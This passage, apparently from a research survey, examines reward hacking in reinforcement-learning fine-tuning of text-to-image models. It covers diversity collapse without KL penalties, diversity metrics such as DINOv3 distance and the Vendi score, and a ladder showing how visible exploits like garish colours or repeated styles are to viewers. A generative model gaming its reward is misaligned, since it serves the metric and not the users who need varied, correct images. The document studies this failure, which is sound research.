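In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a KL penalty, the quality metrics all rose, but the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. With the penalty, the pictures stayed varied and the final PickScore was only slightly lower, at 23.31 instead of 23.41. The evidence for the collapse is mainly the printed images, since the results table has no column for diversity.

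The loss of variety follows from how training uses the reward. PickScore rates one image at a time, so it gives no credit for variety, and training raises the average score. Suppose one possible picture for a prompt scores 23.6 and twenty others, all different, score 23.5. The generator gets the highest average by producing the first picture every time.

The usual KL penalty is an imperfect defense against this loss of variety. Suppose the base model draws a subject in two styles, half the time each, and training shifts it to the first style in 99% of images. The KL divergence that Flow-GRPO penalizes is then 0.64. It rises to only 0.685 at 99.9%, and to 0.693 if the second style disappears completely. DDRL uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from real data to the generator. If the data contain both styles equally, that divergence is 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%, and it grows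 without limit as the second style disappears. DDRL should therefore be better at preserving rare kinds of images. Raising the weight of the ordinary penalty can also work, as Liu and colleagues' run shows, but it still puts little pressure on the model to keep the last few images of a disappearing style.

### How to measure diversity

He and colleagues measured the loss of variety in the experiments for *GARDO*. They generated four images for each of DrawBench's 200 prompts and computed

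$$\text{Div} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the list of features that the image-recognition network DINOv3 extracts from image $i$. If all four images have the same features, the result is 0. Four images form six pairs, so each model's figure averages 1,200 comparisons. The published values appear to be multiplied by 100.

| Training of SD3.5-M | Reward reached | Diversity |
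|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 21.84 |
| GRPO on OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 18.15 |
| GRPO on OCR, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 21.32 |
| GARDO on OCR | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GRPO on GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 |
| GARDO on GenEval | 0.95 | 24.95 |
| DiffusionNFT on GenEval, no penalty | 0.94 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT on GenEval, β = 0.04, 400 steps | 0.72 | 13.87 |
| GARDO with DiffusionNFT on GenEval | 0.95 | 14.57 |

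Without a penalty, diversity fell by 17% under the OCR reward and by 29% under GenEval, so rewards other than preference rewards also reduce diversity. The DiffusionNFT runs lost much more diversity. The penalty did little to prevent this, although the run with the penalty had reached a GenEval score of only 0.72.

GARDO with DiffusionNFT is the clearest example of how such a loss can stay hidden. Its images were a third less diverse than the base model's, but they scored higher on all five quality and preference metrics. The aesthetic score, for example, rose from 5.07 to 5.23, and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17. He et al. present the run as a success at preventing reward hacking, and anyone who compared one image from each model might agree.

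An average distance can also hide a partial collapse. In one set of four images, every pair might be 0.21 apart. In another, three images might be almost the same (0.02 apart) and the fourth 0.40 from each of them. Both sets average 0.21, although a user would find the second much more repetitive. The Vendi score, which Jiang and colleagues used for Janus-Pro, distinguishes them, giving 1.84 effective images for the first set and 1.59 for the second.

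The measured distance also depends on the choice of features. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) uses the same kind of average distance but takes the features from CLIP. Two images of a dog in different poses but the same painterly style may be far apart for a network that responds to shapes and close together for one that responds to style. Liu and colleagues saw convergence in style, so a measure based on features that respond weakly to style could miss part of it.

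Lower diversity can be a sign of improvement. If the base model puts a bench on the wrong side of a bear in half its images and the trained model never does, the trained model's images are more alike because they are correct. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) reports a trade-off of this kind between matching the prompt and diversity. Its 80 human raters picked the image that best fit the prompt but did not judge diversity, which was measured with an automatic score.

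One way around the problem is to ask only about properties that the prompt leaves open. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people judge the diversity of images by a named property, such as color for the prompt "An image of an apple". Apples can be red or green, so variation in color is diversity rather than error.

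*T-DIG* (2026), which describes a method for varying a set of images along an axis the user names, includes a similar human test. Raters saw two sets of four images side by side and scored each set from 1 to 10 for how much it varied along the axis and how well it matched the prompt. One of the two win rates counts a set as better only if it was more varied and matched the prompt at least as well, so mistakes that add variety but weaken the match don't raise that rate.

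Neither study compares a generator before and after reward training. The closest precedent is *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), which collected human ratings of compositional accuracy and skin-tone diversity, using prompts for 100 occupations. A similar test of the PickScore or GenEval runs would require only existing methods and sets of images from each model.

The number of images and the point of comparison also affect the result. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measures diversity and drift with 64 images per prompt, which gives 2,016 pairs, while four images would give only six. It compares versions of SD3.5-M only at the same reward, such as 0.95 on GenEval, because hacking gets worse as training continues, and comparing models after the same number of steps would favor whichever had learned least.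 The paper also leaves out diversity results computed with a network related to the one that supplied a training reward.

### Changes that show only across prompts

A viewer would miss some changes even after looking carefully at many seeds for one prompt. In an extreme case from *PRDP* (2024), which introduces a method for training image generators on rewards at large scale, the reward was an aesthetic score computed from the image alone, and the prompts were 45 names of common animals. Without a penalty, the generator came to produce similar images for all the prompts. A viewer who knows that the prompt was "cat" may notice that the cat is missing, but would have to look at several prompts to discover that the generator draws much the same picture for every animal.

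White backgrounds are a milder case. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) treats them as a sign of reward hacking and reports that an adaptive KL penalty made them less frequent in a DiffusionNFT run. A single object on a white background looks like a normal product photo, so a viewer would notice a problem only after seeing street scenes and landscapes with white backgrounds too. The drift toward cartoons that Black and colleagues described is similar, since one cartoon of a dolphin on a bicycle is unremarkable.

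A person can see a structural artifact, such as a merged giraffe, in a single image. But the base model draws merged giraffes too, so it takes many images to tell whether training made them more common. If the share of images with artifacts doubled from about 14% to 29%, annotators would need to examine about 115 images from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. A rise from 10% to 12% would require about 3,800 from each. The 20 sets in Wang and colleagues' user study could reveal giant lettering but not a moderate rise in malformed hands.

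### A ladder of visibility

The table sorts the exploits by the least that a viewer needs in order to notice them.

| What the viewer needs | What becomes visible | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| One image | Merged or duplicated body parts, malformed letters, stripes, heavy noise, garish colors | Human labels for artifacts (Hong and colleagues) and letters (Zhu and colleagues); judgment for the others |
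| The image and its prompt | Enlarged text that displaces requested content, flat drawings instead of photos, a written number instead of the right count, extra objects | Human votes for missing content (Wang and colleagues), though raters also saw other models' images; judgment for the others |
| The base model's image for the same prompt | Slightly stronger colors, plainer scenes, straighter lettering | Judgment; experts saw a loss of quality under PickScore side by side (Mao and colleagues), but its cause is unclear |
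| Several seeds for one prompt | Convergence on one style, nearly identical pictures | Printed examples and automatic diversity scores; no human data |
| Many prompts | Cartoons or white backgrounds everywhere, the same picture for different prompts, a higher rate of artifacts | Judgment |

There is less human data for the lower rows of the table. People have labeled flaws in individual images and voted on images side by side, but the studies of compositional training never had people judge whether a trained generator had become repetitive.

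How easily viewers notice an exploit can depend on its severity. Colors that are slightly too strong look normal until someone sees the base model's version, while the extreme colors from the HPS runs are obvious at once. Viewers need only two images to notice a complete collapse across seeds, but the 17% fall in diversity under the OCR reward would be hard to see without measuring it.

Flat drawings could arguably go in the first row, because some of them also have objects in impossible proportions. But a drawing of a train with a plain background is a flaw only when the prompt asks for a photo. Likewise, large lettering suits a poster but not a small decal in a jewelry store window.

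A flaw that can't be seen in any single image can still matter. A viewer can reject a garish picture and generate another, but a designer who wants ten ideas for a poster and gets the same one ten times can't fix this by changing the seed.

### Who chooses the images and how people look at them

The teams that report the worst images from Flow-GRPO are usually presenting a competing method. Wang et al., Mao et al. and He et al. each print Flow-GRPO's failures beside their own successes, while Liu et al. print examples in which Flow-GRPO keeps its quality. Both kinds of examples can be genuine and still mislead, because a figure shows only a few of the images generated. Wang et al. had 1,024 test prompts for text rendering and 2,212 for GenEval. A flaw in 1% of images would yield about 10 examples from the first set and 22 from the second, more than enough to fill a figure.

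Researchers proposing a rival method may also not get the best out of Flow-GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained it with the smallest group and batch sizes that worked on FLUX.1-dev. That is a reasonable way to save computing time, but a better-tuned run might have done less damage. They chose images for the user study at random, which removes the bias in selecting examples but not the bias in training Flow-GRPO.

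There were few raters, and those in Mao and colleagues' study were experts who had just agreed on what counts as an artifact. They were therefore more likely to find one than typical viewers would be.

Both studies also showed images side by side, which made the differences easier to see. Neither showed a trained model's image alone or reports how long people looked. Kamath and colleagues' annotators judged individual images, but their study compared finished generators rather than one generator before and after training, and it analyzed only content. No published study of these exploits seems to have timed its viewers or asked them whether a single image looked wrong.

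Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the side-by-side view helps. Suppose a viewer's impression of an image's quality varies at random, and the average impressions of the two models' images differ by $d$ standard deviations. Then the better model wins a side-by-side comparison with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A viewer who sees one image and has to say which model made it is right with probability at most $\Phi(d/2)$.

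Adv-GRPO's win rate of 85.3% over Flow-GRPO for aesthetics under the OCR reward corresponds to $d = 1.48$. At that value, a viewer shown a single image would correctly identify which model made it about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the win rate were 70%, the viewer would be right about 64% of the time. These figures are probably too high for everyday use, because they assume the viewer already knows what both models' images look like and is trying to tell them apart.
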